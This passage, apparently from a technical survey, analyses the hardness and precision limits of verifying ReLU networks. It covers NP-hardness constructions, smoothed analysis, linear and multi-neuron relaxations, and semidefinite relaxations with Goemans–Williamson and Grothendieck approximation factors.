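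Most inputs between 0 and 1 are not codes, and the network has to reject them. It cannot change a bad input into a code, since *Iterated Narrow Networks* notes that any continuous map from an interval into the set of infinite codes is constant. Instead, the network measures an error. It repeatedly applies a map that removes the first digit if that digit is 1 or 3 and otherwise returns 1, which further rounds leave unchanged. The input 0.3 becomes 0.2, which starts with the digit 0, so the error is 1. After n rounds, the error is 0 at exactly the 2ⁿ codes for n variables.

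This map jumps at 1/4 and 3/4, so the actual network replaces the jumps with very steep lines. These lines create a few extra zeros, but only next to codes with fewer than n digits. A cleaning stage treats such an input as if the missing digits were 1. In each layer, two units do the arithmetic and the other two carry values forward.

The output is the number of unsatisfied clauses plus m times the error. Its minimum is 0 for a satisfiable formula. If every assignment leaves nearly an eighth of the clauses unsatisfied, the minimum is at least (1/8 − η)m for any fixed η > 0 and large enough m. Håstad's theorem shows that distinguishing these cases is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can estimate the minimum of a width-4 network on [0, 1] with an additive error much below m/16, unless P = NP. A similar network has a maximum of either 1/4 or 0, so approximating the maximum within a factor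 is also hard with one input.

The grid search fails on these networks because they are extremely steep. For ten variables and ten clauses, the steep lines are 4⁻³³² wide, or about 10⁻²⁰⁰. The hardness result requires exact arithmetic with long numbers. If a one-input network accepts only 32-bit floating-point numbers between 0 and 1, a computer can try all of the roughly one billion possible inputs. The theorem therefore describes how the difficulty grows with the number of digits, and it does not imply that any one-input network running on ordinary hardware is hard to check.

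The problem is easy for networks of width 1, even in exact arithmetic, because each layer applies a monotone function to a single number, and the result has at most 2h + 2 linear pieces after h layers. The difficulty for widths 2 and 3 remains open for arbitrary inputs in [0, 1]. According to *Iterated Narrow Networks*, it is undecidable whether a repeated width-4 block with four inputs ever reaches a given set of outputs if the number of repetitions is unlimited.

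### Random noise in the weights

All of these networks have carefully chosen weights, so the hardness may depend on that choice. Smoothed analysis is a way to test this. An adversary picks any instance, each number in it receives a small independent random error, and the algorithm's running time is averaged over the errors. An algorithm is fast in this sense if, for every instance the adversary might pick, its average time is polynomial in the size of the instance and in 1/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Spielman and Teng introduced smoothed analysis to explain why the simplex method for linear programming is fast in practice.

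Soltanalian applies smoothed analysis to exact verification of ReLU networks. Each weight and bias receives Gaussian noise, and the result is rounded to a fixed number of binary digits and clipped to the range from −2 to 2. The input box and output threshold stay the same. His theorem sets the standard deviation of the noise at 2⁻¹¹, about 0.0005, for weights of size up to 1. If a sound and complete verifier had a polynomial average running time at this noise level for every starting network, then every problem in NP would have a randomised polynomial-time algorithm that is usually right. NP would then be contained in BPP, which researchers consider almost as unlikely as P = NP. The result holds even for networks with one hidden layer and at most three inputs to each hidden unit.

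The proof depends on comparing the gap with the total effect of the noise. The threshold is 19m/60, so the maximum of the clause network is at least m/60 above it for satisfiable formulas and at least m/60 below it for the others. The network has at most 14m + 4 parameters, and each can move the output by only a limited amount:

- an error in a weight or bias of a hidden unit changes the output by at most twice its size, because the inputs are at most 1 and the clipped output weights at most 2;
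- an error in an output weight changes the output by at most half or two thirds of its size, because the hidden units never output more than that.

Adding these limits gives about 22.2 per clause. A Gaussian error has an average size of 0.8σ, so the average total effect is at most 22.2 × 0.8 × 2⁻¹¹·m, or about 0.0087m. The margin is nearly twice as large, at m/60, or about 0.0167m. For 1,000 clauses, the margin is 16.7 and the average effect is at most about 8.7. Because the errors are independent, the total varies around its average by only about 0.1. The probability that the noise changes the correct answer is at most e^(−m/8), which is below 0.0004 for the formulas of at least 64 clauses that the proof uses.

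A randomised algorithm for 3-SAT would therefore build the network for a formula, add the noise, run the verifier for a limited time and report the formula as satisfiable if the verifier finds the network unsafe. The algorithm would be wrong only if the noise changed the answer, the verifier ran out of time or the simulated noise was inaccurate, and the chance that any of these happens is small.

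The margin has to grow with the network because the bound on the effect of the noise grows with the number of clauses, m. Ordinary 3-SAT guarantees only that an unsatisfiable formula leaves at least one clause unsatisfied, which gives a margin of 1/6 however many clauses there are. The noise bound exceeds 1/6 at about 20 clauses. Håstad's theorem gives a margin proportional to m. Soltanalian illustrated the difference by joining up to 128 copies of a network for eight clauses. As copies were added, the noise level at which the argument succeeded half the time stayed near 0.0011 if every copy contributed to the margin, but fell from 0.0012 to 0.0000085 if only one did.

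His bound on the noise is conservative, since it assumes that all the errors push the output in the same direction. He also computed the exact maxima of small noisy networks with three inputs per block. At a noise level of 0.042, about 80 times that in the theorem, the answer was still correct in 70% of cases with one block and 99% with 128 blocks. At 0.063, the noise shifted the maxima systematically, and adding blocks no longer made the answer reliable.

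The theorem concerns exact verifiers, but its margin is wide enough to cover slightly approximate ones too. With high probability, for large m, the noise moves the maximum by less than 0.01m. The maximum is then above 0.323m for satisfiable formulas and below 0.31m for the others, so an algorithm that guaranteed an upper bound within a factor of 1.04 on the noisy networks would also decide 3-SAT. The constructions that rule out larger factors are much more fragile. Subtracting a constant from the clause network leaves a margin of 1/6 again, the distant adversarial example needs a bias far outside the range from −2 to 2, and the one-input network stores its data in a string of digits, of which noise of 2⁻¹¹ would erase all but the first five or six.

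The average in the theorem is only over the noise, and the starting network is still the worst case. Networks trained on ordinary data may be far from that worst case. Soltanalian also notes that fast exact algorithms remain possible for networks with a fixed number of inputs, a bounded number of units that can switch state within the input box, or a monotone output.

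## What polynomial-time verifiers compute and where they lose precision

Unless P = NP, any polynomial-time verifier that handles every ReLU network must return loose bounds on some of them. The common fast verifiers are loose even on networks much simpler than those used in the hardness proofs, including the cut network of a graph with three nodes. These verifiers replace the network with a relaxation, an easier problem that allows every output the network can produce and others besides, so its largest output is an upper bound on the network's true maximum. The main relaxations, from loosest to tightest, are interval bounds, bound propagation and the triangle linear program.

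### Interval bounds

Interval bounds start from the input box and give every unit a range [l, u] that is guaranteed to contain its value. The upper bound of a weighted sum uses the upper bound of each input with a positive weight and the lower bound of each input with a negative weight, and the lower bound does the reverse. A ReLU unit turns the range [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. Computing all the bounds takes about twice as much work as running the network once.

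The crude bound 4e − 1 for the network |x₁ − x₂| − 1 was an interval bound. It is loose because it bounds the two hidden units separately, although they are never active together. The same looseness occurs at every edge of the cut network, which sums |x_i − x_j| over the edges of a graph. On the unit box, both units of an edge have the range [0, 1], so the interval bound is twice the number of edges. For a triangle graph, the bound is 6 and the true maximum is 2.

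### Two lines for each unit

Bound propagation keeps a linear function of the inputs for each unit, so that terms can cancel before it takes a maximum. A unit whose input z has lower bound l ≥ 0 outputs z, and a unit whose input has upper bound u ≤ 0 outputs 0. Only the uncertain units, those with l < 0 < u, need an approximation.

Over the range of an uncertain unit, the graph of the ReLU function is flat from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and then rises to (u, u). The function is convex, so the straight line between the two end points lies on or above it. This line has slope u/(u − l). A parallel line through the origin lies on or below the function, because its slope is between 0 and 1. Fast-Lin, the method of Weng and colleagues, uses these two lines:

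(u/(u − l))·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ (u/(u − l))·(z − l).

For a ReLU with input range [l, u], where l < 0 < u, the gap between the linear upper and lower bounds at input 0 is −ul/(u − l). This is 0.5 for the range [−1, 1] but 0.095 for [−0.1, 1.9], which is just as wide. Units whose input range extends only slightly past zero on one side therefore lose little precision, and the bound is exact if no unit changes state within the ball.

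An upper bound on the output takes one backward pass through the network:

1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the units in the last hidden layer.
2. Replace each uncertain unit with its upper line if its coefficient is positive and with its lower line if its coefficient is negative.
3. Write each z as a weighted sum of the units in the layer before, collect the terms, and repeat from step 2 until only the inputs remain.

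The result is a linear function a·x + b that is at least as large as the output everywhere in the ball. Its maximum over a ball of radius e around x₀ is a·x₀ + b + e·‖a‖. Here ‖a‖ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients for an ℓ∞ ball, their ℓ₂ norm for an ℓ₂ ball, and their largest absolute value for an ℓ₁ ball.

The function max(x₁, x₂) can be written as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). On the unit box [0, 1]², the input to the ReLU lies between −1 and 1, so its upper line is (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2, and adding x₂ bounds the output by (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2. This bound equals 1 at the centre of the box. Both its coefficients are 1/2 and the box has half-width e = 1/2, so the bound's maximum is 1 + ½(½ + ½) = 1.5. The interval bound is 2 and the true maximum is 1.

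In the cut network, the upper lines for the two units of an edge are (z + 1)/2 and (−z + 1)/2, where z = x_i − x_j. The z terms cancel and the lines add up to 1, so Fast-Lin's bound for the triangle graph is 3. For |x₁ − x₂| − 1, the same cancellation gives a bound of 2e − 1, which is the true maximum.

The pass needs a range for every hidden unit, and Fast-Lin finds these ranges with further backward passes, one layer at a time starting from the input. For m layers of n units, this takes on the order of m²n³ steps. Errors also build up, because a loose range in an early layer widens the gap between the lines, which loosens the ranges in later layers.

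### Choosing the lower line

The lower line need not be parallel to the upper one. Any line through the origin with a slope a between 0 and 1 stays on or below the ReLU function. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, use this freedom in a method called CROWN. They choose the slope that minimises the area between the line and the function, which is

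a·l²/2 + (1 − a)·u²/2.

This expression is linear in a, so it is smallest at either a = 0 or a = 1. CROWN sets a = 1 if u ≥ |l| and a = 0 otherwise. On larger networks for recognising digits and small photographs, its certified radii were 19% to 26% larger than Fast-Lin's, and it took at most about twice as long. CROWN also handles smooth activation functions such as tanh and the sigmoid.

A smaller relaxation area does not always give a better bound. For example, x − 2·ReLU(x) equals −|x|, so its maximum for x between −1 and 2 is 0. Because the ReLU has a negative coefficient, the upper bound replaces ReLU(x) with its lower line a·x, which gives (1 − 2a)·x.

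| Method | Slope a | Upper bound on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-Lin | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| CROWN | 1 | 1 |
| Best slope | 1/2 | 0 |

The best slope depends on the rest of the network, but CROWN's rule uses only the unit's own range. Successors such as α-CROWN optimize the slopes with gradient methods. Every choice of slopes between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the search can stop at any time. If the ranges of the units stay fixed, the best slopes give the same bound as the triangle linear program.

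### The triangle linear program

The triangle relaxation uses both of the extreme lower lines at once. For an uncertain unit with input z and output y, it requires

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The points (z, y) that satisfy these constraints form a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). It is the smallest convex set that contains the graph of the ReLU function on [l, u]. Adding the equations for the weighted sums gives a linear program that can be solved in polynomial time, and its optimum is an upper bound on the network's output. The tightest version also finds each unit's range this way, with two linear programs per unit.

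On the cut network, this extra computation gives no tighter bound than Fast-Lin. For each edge, the two upper constraints limit the sum of the two outputs to (z + 1)/2 + (−z + 1)/2 = 1, so the optimum is at most the number of edges. It reaches that value at the midpoint of the box, where every input is 1/2 and z = 0 for every edge. The constraints there allow both units to output 1/2, so each edge contributes 1, while the real network outputs 0.

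The linear program therefore returns the number of edges for every graph, which is no better than counting them. This bound is at most twice the true maximum. On complete graphs, where every pair of nodes has an edge, the ratio approaches 2 as the number of nodes grows.

| Nodes in a complete graph | Triangle linear program | True maximum | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 1.5 |
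| 10 | 45 | 25 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 2,500 | 1.98 |

For an even number n of nodes, the factor is 2 − 2/n.

The same loss appears in the certified radius. If we subtract 1 from the output of the triangle graph's network and center an ℓ∞ ball of radius e at the midpoint, the true maximum over the ball is 4e − 1, while the linear program returns 6e − 1. The robustness radius is therefore 1/4, but the linear program certifies only 1/6 and interval bounds only 1/12.

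With a second hidden layer, the factor can be unbounded. Suppose the triangle graph's output g goes into one more unit, ReLU(g − 5/2). The true maximum is 0 because g never exceeds 2, but the relaxation allows g = 3 and so returns 1/2.

### The convex relaxation barrier

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) showed in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that existing verifiers based on linear programming share a limit on how closely they can approximate the true radius. Their framework covers every verifier, including Fast-Lin and CROWN, that replaces each activation function with a convex lower bound and a concave upper bound over the unit's range. For ReLU units, the triangle relaxation is the tightest in this family.

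Some verifiers work on the dual problem instead, in which every candidate solution gives a valid bound and the task is to find the best one. Salman and colleagues proved that the dual of the triangle program and the dual taken directly from the exact problem both have the same optimum as the triangle program, so neither can give a tighter bound than the triangle relaxation.

To see how much the limit matters in practice, they solved the triangle program exactly, including the two linear programs for each hidden unit. This took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines. They compared the results with those of a faster greedy method, which computes bounds in essentially the same way as Fast-Lin, and with those of an exact solver that had up to an hour per image. The table gives the robust error of networks with two hidden layers of 100 units on handwritten digits.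 Robust error is the share of test images that the network misclassifies or that an attacker can make it misclassify by changing each pixel by at most e. For each verifier, the table gives the share of images it fails to certify.

| Training | e | Exact solver | Triangle program | Greedy method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | between 10.16% and 13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| Ordinary | 0.03 | between 20.43% and 48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
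| Against attacks | 0.1 | between 16.25% and 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| For easy certification | 0.1 | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
| For easy certification | 0.3 | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

The first three rows report ranges because the exact solver ran out of time on some images. Even the upper ends of these ranges are far below the figures from the triangle program. The gap almost disappears in the last two rows, where the training procedure rewarded networks that a relaxation can certify. The looseness therefore depends heavily on the network, and the experiment gives little evidence about networks of other sizes or those produced by later training methods.

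Salman and colleagues trace the loss of precision to three sources: the relaxation treats each unit's range separately and ignores correlations within a layer, the ranges get looser from one layer to the next, and every uncertain unit adds some error. Weng and colleagues had found a sign of the barrier a year earlier on their smallest digit network, where solving the linear programs in full raised the average certified ℓ∞ radius by only about 3%, although the exact radius was about 2.5 times as large.

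### Bounding several units together

The triangle is the tightest relaxation for a unit if we know only the range of its input z. We can get a tighter one by considering the separate inputs that make up z. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) develops such a relaxation, which still handles one unit at a time. It also presents a fast algorithm based on this relaxation that beats the strongest possible method within the barrier on a set of benchmark networks.

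One example is max(x₁, x₂), which a network can compute as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). On the unit box, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is at most 1 − x₂, because x₁ and x₂ are both at most 1. Adding x₂ to both sides gives an upper bound of 1 on the output, which is exact, while the triangle relaxation gives 1.5. A relaxation that bounds the ReLU using only the difference x₁ − x₂ cannot include this constraint, because the constraint also depends on x₂ itself.

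This improvement doesn't help on the cut network. The tightest relaxation of the unit ReLU(x_i − x_j) over both its inputs is y ≤ min(x_i, 1 − x_j), which allows y = 1/2 at x_i = x_j = 1/2. Each edge can still contribute 1, so the bound is again the number of edges.

Multi-neuron relaxations bound groups of units in a layer jointly, using the convex hull of each group's possible inputs and outputs, which is the smallest convex set that contains them all. If one group contains all six units of the triangle graph, the bound is exactly 2, because no split of three nodes cuts all three edges. On a large complete graph, grouping the units for each set of three nodes limits every triangle to 2 and the total to two thirds of the number of edges, so the factor falls from nearly 2 to about 4/3.

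For any fixed k, multi-neuron relaxations with groups of size k still lose a factor close to 2 on some cut networks. Suppose a graph has no cycle with k or fewer edges. The edges in any group of k units then contain no cycle, so some split of the nodes cuts all of them. Averaging this split with its mirror image, where the two sides swap, puts every input and every unit in the group at 1/2. The point with all these values at 1/2 therefore lies in the convex hull of every group, so the relaxation allows each edge to contribute 1. However, some graphs of this kind have a maximum cut of barely more than half the edges. Deleting an edge from each of the few short cycles in a large random graph with many edges per node produces such a graph.

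Relaxing a whole layer as one group is exact for networks with one hidden layer, because their output is a linear function of the units, and a linear function has the same maximum over a set and over its convex hull. But because it is exact, this relaxation gives the maximum cut on cut networks, so computing it is NP-hard.

With two hidden layers, even the whole-layer relaxation fails. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, give an example with two inputs between −1 and 1. The first layer has two units:

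u₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5), u₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5).

The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|. The first layer can produce (2, 0) and (0, 2), but when both units are active their sum is −2x₁ − 1, which is at most 1. The smallest possible output is therefore 1, attained at u = (0.5, 0.5). The midpoint of (2, 0) and (0, 2) is (1, 1), which lies in the convex hull of the first layer's possible outputs and makes the network's output 0. A relaxation that handles the layers one at a time must include this point, so its lower bound is at most 0.

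Mao and colleagues prove that the error can be arbitrarily large for every input polytope. Their proof multiplies the output weights by a large constant, but the example above shows a failure that does not depend on the output's scale. If we subtract 1/2 from the output, the output is always at least 1/2, but the relaxation's lower bound is at most −1/2, so the relaxation cannot prove that the output is positive.

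The limit remains even if the relaxation spans several layers at once. A relaxation that spans all the layers is exact, but one that spans only a fixed fraction of them at a time, even 99%, has arbitrarily large errors on some networks. The proof takes a bad example and inserts layers between its two halves that pass values on unchanged, so many that no group of layers relaxed together reaches from one half to the other.

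### Networks that are easy to bound

A verifier may not need to handle every network if the designer can choose one that is easy to bound, and networks are often trained with this aim. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) note in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* that the best methods for training certifiable networks at the time used interval bounds, the loosest of all, and considerably reduced ordinary accuracy. Tighter relaxations make the training problem harder to optimise.

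Choosing a different network does not always let interval bounds certify the full robustness radius. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) proves this for three points on a line, with a positive label for 0 and negative labels for −2 and 2. The function 1 − |x| classifies them with a robustness radius of 1 at each point, but there is no ReLU network for which interval bounds certify every radius below 1 at all three points. Such a network would have to be positive on (−1, 1) and, by continuity, output 0 at both −1 and 1. But whenever a network gives the same output at two points, interval bounds on some smaller interval strictly between them include that output. So there is an interval inside (−1, 1) where interval bounds cannot rule out an output of 0, although the network is positive there.

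If we write the function as 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), the interval lower bound on [−e, e] is 1 − 2e, which certifies only radii below 1/2 at the point 0.

The theorem depends on requiring certification at every radius up to 1. Baader and colleagues cite an earlier result that some ReLU network approximates any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired, with interval bounds equally close to the true bounds on every box. So for any fixed radius below 1, interval bounds can certify some network at all three points. Mirman and colleagues suggest that their theorem explains why certified accuracy lags far behind ordinary accuracy, but the theorem is not enough to explain that gap on its own.

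Their result for one hidden layer is harder to avoid because it holds at a fixed radius α. If there are 2/α + 5 or more points, spaced 2 apart with alternating labels, interval bounds cannot certify the radius α at every point for any network with one hidden layer, even though some of these networks are robust at every point. The threshold is 9 points for α = 1/2 and 25 for α = 0.1.

Tighter relaxations can handle more functions exactly. Baader and colleagues ask which functions some ReLU network can represent so that the relaxation gives exact bounds on every box:

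- For one input, interval bounds can handle all monotone piecewise linear functions but not all convex ones.
- The triangle relaxation can handle the convex ones too, and multi-neuron relaxations can handle every continuous piecewise linear function of one input.
- For two inputs, the triangle relaxation fails even for max(x₁, x₂). No finite ReLU network that computes this function has exact triangle bounds on every box.

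The last failure is striking because the function increases in both inputs, so evaluating it at the upper corner of the box gives the exact maximum. The whole-layer relaxation is exact for this function on every box, since one hidden layer is enough to compute it.

Mao and colleagues also show that, for every network f and every input polytope X, some equivalent network has exact whole-layer bounds on X. They append a step that clips the output to the range from m to M, the true minimum and maximum of f on X. As they acknowledge, this is not a practical method, because one has to know m and M already. They contrast the theorem with the impossibility result for the triangle relaxation, but the two make different demands. For a single fixed X, interval bounds are enough. The network

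M − ReLU(M − m − ReLU(f(x) − m))

has the same outputs as f on X. However loose the range for f is, the inner unit is never negative, so the outer one lies between 0 and M − m and the output between m and M. The impossibility result for the triangle relaxation requires exact bounds on every box at once.

### Losses that a better algorithm could avoid

These limits concern what a particular relaxation returns, so they would hold even if P = NP and someone found a fast exact verifier. They do not apply to algorithms that work differently. The hardness theorems apply to all polynomial-time algorithms but need an assumption from complexity theory.

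On the cut network, the triangle linear program can overestimate the maximum by a factor of almost 2. Semidefinite relaxations reduce this factor to about 1.14, so most of the loss comes from the choice of relaxation rather than from NP-hardness. Approximating the maximum cut is known to be NP-hard only for factors below 17/16.

The triangle relaxation can underestimate the robustness radius by any factor. The any-factor argument uses two three-node networks K·f(x) − c, with inputs starting at x = 0 and c = 1. For the network with edge weights 1, −3 and −3, the true ℓ∞ radius is 1. In a ball of radius t, the relaxation allows the positive edge to contribute 2t at x = 0, where the negative edges contribute nothing. The upper bound on the output is therefore 2Kt − (1 − t), which gives a certified radius of 1/(2K + 1). This is 1/21 for K = 10, and the true radius is 2K + 1 times the certified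 one, a factor that grows without limit as K increases.

With weights 1, 1 and −3 and the same K, the certified radius equals the true radius, 1/41. The linear program thus certifies similar radii for two networks whose true radii differ by a factor of 41.

Checking the three possible cuts would distinguish these two networks immediately. Complete verifiers do something similar on a larger scale with branch and bound. They run a fast relaxation and, if the answer is inconclusive, split the problem by the state of a ReLU unit (Zhang, Bandara et al., 2025, *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*). But the number of cuts doubles with every node added to the graph, and unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can tell the two kinds of network apart on all graphs.

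## When semidefinite relaxations come with a proven approximation factor

A semidefinite relaxation replaces the numbers in a hard problem with vectors. It takes longer to solve than the triangle linear program, but for some problems its value is at most a fixed multiple of the true optimum on every instance. Maximum cut is the best-known example, so the guarantee covers cut networks, which sum |x_i − x_j| over the edges of a graph. The guarantee also holds for a wider class of networks with one hidden layer, but it fails after small changes to that class.

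### From signs to unit vectors

A cut of a graph can be described by labeling each node i with s_i = 1 or s_i = −1 according to its side. An edge between i and j then contributes (1 − s_i·s_j)/2, which is 1 if the labels differ and 0 if they agree. The maximum cut is the largest sum of these contributions over all choices of labels.

The relaxation replaces each label s_i with a unit vector v_i, in as many dimensions as the graph has nodes. It replaces each product s_i·s_j with the inner product v_i·v_j, which is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Every original labeling corresponds to a choice of vectors that all lie on one line, so the relaxed optimum is at least the maximum cut.

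The vector problem is much easier than the original because its objective depends only on the vectors' inner products. A symmetric table of numbers lists the inner products of some set of vectors exactly when it is positive semidefinite, meaning that it has no negative eigenvalues. These tables form a convex set, and the objective is linear in their entries. The problem is therefore a semidefinite program, which polynomial-time algorithms can solve to any desired accuracy.

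We can solve the program by hand for the triangle graph. The squared length of v₁ + v₂ + v₃ is nonnegative and equals 3 plus twice the sum of the three inner products, so the inner products add up to at least −3/2. The objective is therefore at most (3 + 3/2)/2 = 9/4. Three vectors in a plane at 120° to each other attain this value. The true maximum is 2, and the triangle linear program gives 3.

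The same calculation for a complete graph with n nodes gives n²/4, which equals the maximum cut when n is even. With 100 nodes, the semidefinite program returns the correct value of 2,500, about half the linear program's bound.

### The Goemans–Williamson factor

Goemans and Williamson (1995), in *Improved Approximation Algorithms for Maximum Cut and Satisfiability Problems Using Semidefinite Programming*, proved that the relaxed optimum is never more than 1.139 times the maximum cut. In their proof, they turn the vectors back into labels by picking a random hyperplane through the origin and grouping the nodes by which side their vectors lie on.

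The hyperplane separates two vectors at an angle θ with probability θ/π, so their edge adds θ/π to the cut on average. The program counts the same edge as (1 − cos θ)/2. The ratio of the program's count to the average is largest at about 133.6°, where it is 0.845/0.742 ≈ 1.138. The average cut is therefore at least the program's value divided by 1.139, and some cut is at least as large as the average.

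In the triangle, each edge is cut with probability 120/180 = 2/3, so the average cut is 2, which is the maximum. The five-node cycle comes closer to the worst case. Its semidefinite program has value 4.52 and its maximum cut is 4, a ratio of 1.131.

A verifier only needs to solve the semidefinite program, since the rounding step is needed only for the proof. An attacker can use the rounding to find an input whose output is, on average, at least 1/1.139 of the maximum.

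The same approximation factor applies to the robustness radius. Suppose we subtract a threshold τ > 0 from the cut network's output and take the midpoint of the unit box as the input. If C is the maximum cut, the largest output over the ℓ∞ ball of radius e is 2eC − τ, so the radius is τ/(2C). If the semidefinite program returns S as its bound on C, the certified radius is τ/(2S), which is too small by the factor S/C. For the triangle with τ = 1, the true radius is 1/4, the semidefinite program certifies 2/9, and the linear program certifies 1/6.

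Whether some polynomial-time algorithm achieves a factor between Håstad's limit of 17/16 (1.0625) and 1.138 depends on the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. A unique game is a label-cover puzzle in which each label at one end of an edge allows exactly one label at the other end. If some labelling satisfies every edge, it is easy to find, because choosing a label for one node determines the labels of all the nodes connected to it. Under the conjecture, for every δ > 0, with enough labels, it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles where some labelling satisfies a 1 − δ share of the edges from puzzles where no labelling satisfies more than a δ share.

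Khot, Kindler, Mossel and O'Donnell (2007) showed in *Optimal Inapproximability Results for MAX-CUT and Other 2-Variable CSPs?* that if the Unique Games Conjecture holds and P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm for MAX-CUT has a better approximation factor than Goemans and Williamson's. The conjecture is still open.

### From cut networks to Grothendieck's inequality

A similar guarantee covers every network that meets four conditions: it has one hidden layer, its hidden units have no biases, its output weights are not negative, and the input box is centred at the origin. Take the box where every input lies between −1 and 1. Multiply each unit's input weights by its output weight to get a vector u_i, so that the output is

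h(x) = the sum over the hidden units of ReLU(u_i·x).

Since ReLU(z) = (|z| + z)/2, this equals half of the sum of all |u_i·x|, plus half of u₀·x, where u₀ is the sum of all the u_i. Replacing x with −x leaves the absolute values unchanged and reverses the sign of u₀·x. The box contains −x whenever it contains x, so at the maximum u₀·x is not negative, and we can write |u₀·x| in its place:

output maximum = ½ · the maximum over the box of |u₀·x| + |u₁·x| + … + |u_m·x|.

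Let A be the matrix with rows u₀ to u_m. The maximum on the right is the infinity-to-one norm of A, which is the largest sum of the absolute values of the entries of Ax when every entry of x is between −1 and 1. It also equals the maximum of the sum of A_ij·s_i·x_j over all signs s_i and x_j. Replacing every sign with a unit vector gives a semidefinite program, as it does for the maximum cut.

Grothendieck's inequality, from 1953, states that the optimum over vectors is at most a constant times the optimum over signs, with the same constant for every matrix of every size. The best constant is unknown, but it is between 1.67 and 1.783. Jean-Louis Krivine's proof of the upper bound again uses random hyperplanes, with one additional step.

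1. If p and q are unit vectors and a random hyperplane gives each of them a sign, the average product of the two signs is (2/π)·arcsin(p·q). This is not proportional to p·q. The entries of A can be positive or negative, so errors in the individual terms can add up to more than the total.
2. Let c = ln(1 + √2) ≈ 0.881. Krivine replaces the optimal vectors p_i and q_j with new unit vectors whose inner products are sin(c·p_i·q_j). They exist because sine is a sum of powers, and each power of an inner product is itself an inner product of longer vectors. Their squared length is sinh(c), which is 1 for this value of c.
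3. The arcsine now cancels the sine, so the average product of signs is (2c/π)·(p_i·q_j) for every pair. The average total is therefore 2c/π times the vector optimum, and some choice of signs does at least as well. The factor is π/(2c) ≈ 1.782.

Alon and Naor (2006), in *Approximating the Cut-Norm via Grothendieck's Inequality*, turned such arguments into polynomial-time algorithms that find the signs.

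For example, the maximum of ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) with both inputs between −1 and 1 is 2. Here u₀·x = 2x₁, and at the vector optimum x₁ is parallel to the vector for u₀ and x₂ is perpendicular to it. The semidefinite program's value is then (2 + √2 + √2)/2 ≈ 2.41, while the triangle linear program gives 3.

Polynomial-time algorithms can approximate the ℓ∞ robustness radius of these networks within a constant factor. If a classifier's margin is h(x) − τ and the input is the origin, the radius is τ divided by the maximum of h over the box, so the factor of 1.783 also applies to the radius. Cut networks belong to this class once we move the centre of their box to the origin, so the 17/16 barrier still applies to the class.

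In *Semidefinite Relaxation and Nonconvex Quadratic Optimization*, Nesterov (1998) proved a factor of π/2 ≈ 1.571 for maximising the sum of A_ij·x_i·x_j over signs x_i when A is positive semidefinite. Rounding the relaxation's unit vectors v_i with a random hyperplane gives signs whose expected objective value is 2/π times the sum of A_ij·arcsin(v_i·v_j). The power series of arcsin(t) − t has no negative coefficients, and raising every entry of a positive semidefinite matrix to the same whole power leaves it positive semidefinite, so replacing each arcsine with its argument cannot increase the sum. The expected value is therefore at least 2/π times the relaxation's optimum.

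This bound applies to a network that computes the sum of |A_i·x| over the rows of a positive semidefinite matrix A, because setting the signs s equal to the input x then maximizes the output. Maximum cut can also be written with a positive semidefinite matrix, but Goemans and Williamson's factor is smaller. The product s_i·s_j of the labels of two different vertices always enters the cut with a negative sign, so the relaxation and the cut can be compared edge by edge.

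### What the ReLU verifiers return on these networks

The maximum-cut program takes a graph as input, but a verifier takes a network's weights and must handle any network. Researchers at Stanford proposed two semidefinite programs for verifying networks in 2018.

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, bound the output through its gradient. The output at any point of an ℓ∞ ball of radius e around x₀ is at most the output at x₀ plus e times the largest ℓ₁ norm of the gradient within the ball. With one hidden layer, the gradient depends on the input only through the slopes of the units, and a ReLU unit has slope 0 or 1. Their semidefinite program lets every slope take any value between 0 and 1, whether or not any input produces that combination, and then replaces the slopes and the directions of change with vectors. I will call it the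 gradient program because it does not use the activations themselves.

For networks that meet the four conditions, the gradient program loses accuracy only by replacing scalars with vectors. With nonnegative output weights, the best slopes are 1 for units with a positive input and 0 for the others, which are the network's actual slopes. The program is then the Grothendieck relaxation, which has an approximation factor of 1.783. The matrix printed in the paper attaches one linear term to the wrong variables. Taken as written, it gives an upper bound of 1 on ReLU(x₁ − x₂) when both inputs lie between −1 and 1, although the maximum is 2. The factor applies to the formula just before the matrix, which is correct.

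Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, treat the activations as variables, which works for any number of layers. Their semidefinite program uses the fact that y = ReLU(z) exactly when y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y·(y − z) = 0. It represents the number 1 by a unit vector e, and each input and hidden unit by a vector whose inner product with e is the value of that input or unit. The third condition then means that the vector y lies on a sphere that has the vector z as a diameter.

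On this sphere, the largest value of y·e is (z·e + |z|)/2, where |z| is the length of z. This is the vector version of the ReLU formula (z + |z|)/2. Summing over the units gives the Grothendieck relaxation again, so the gradient and activation programs return the same bound for networks that meet the four conditions. Neither paper states an approximation factor, but this derivation gives both programs a factor of 1.783 on these networks.

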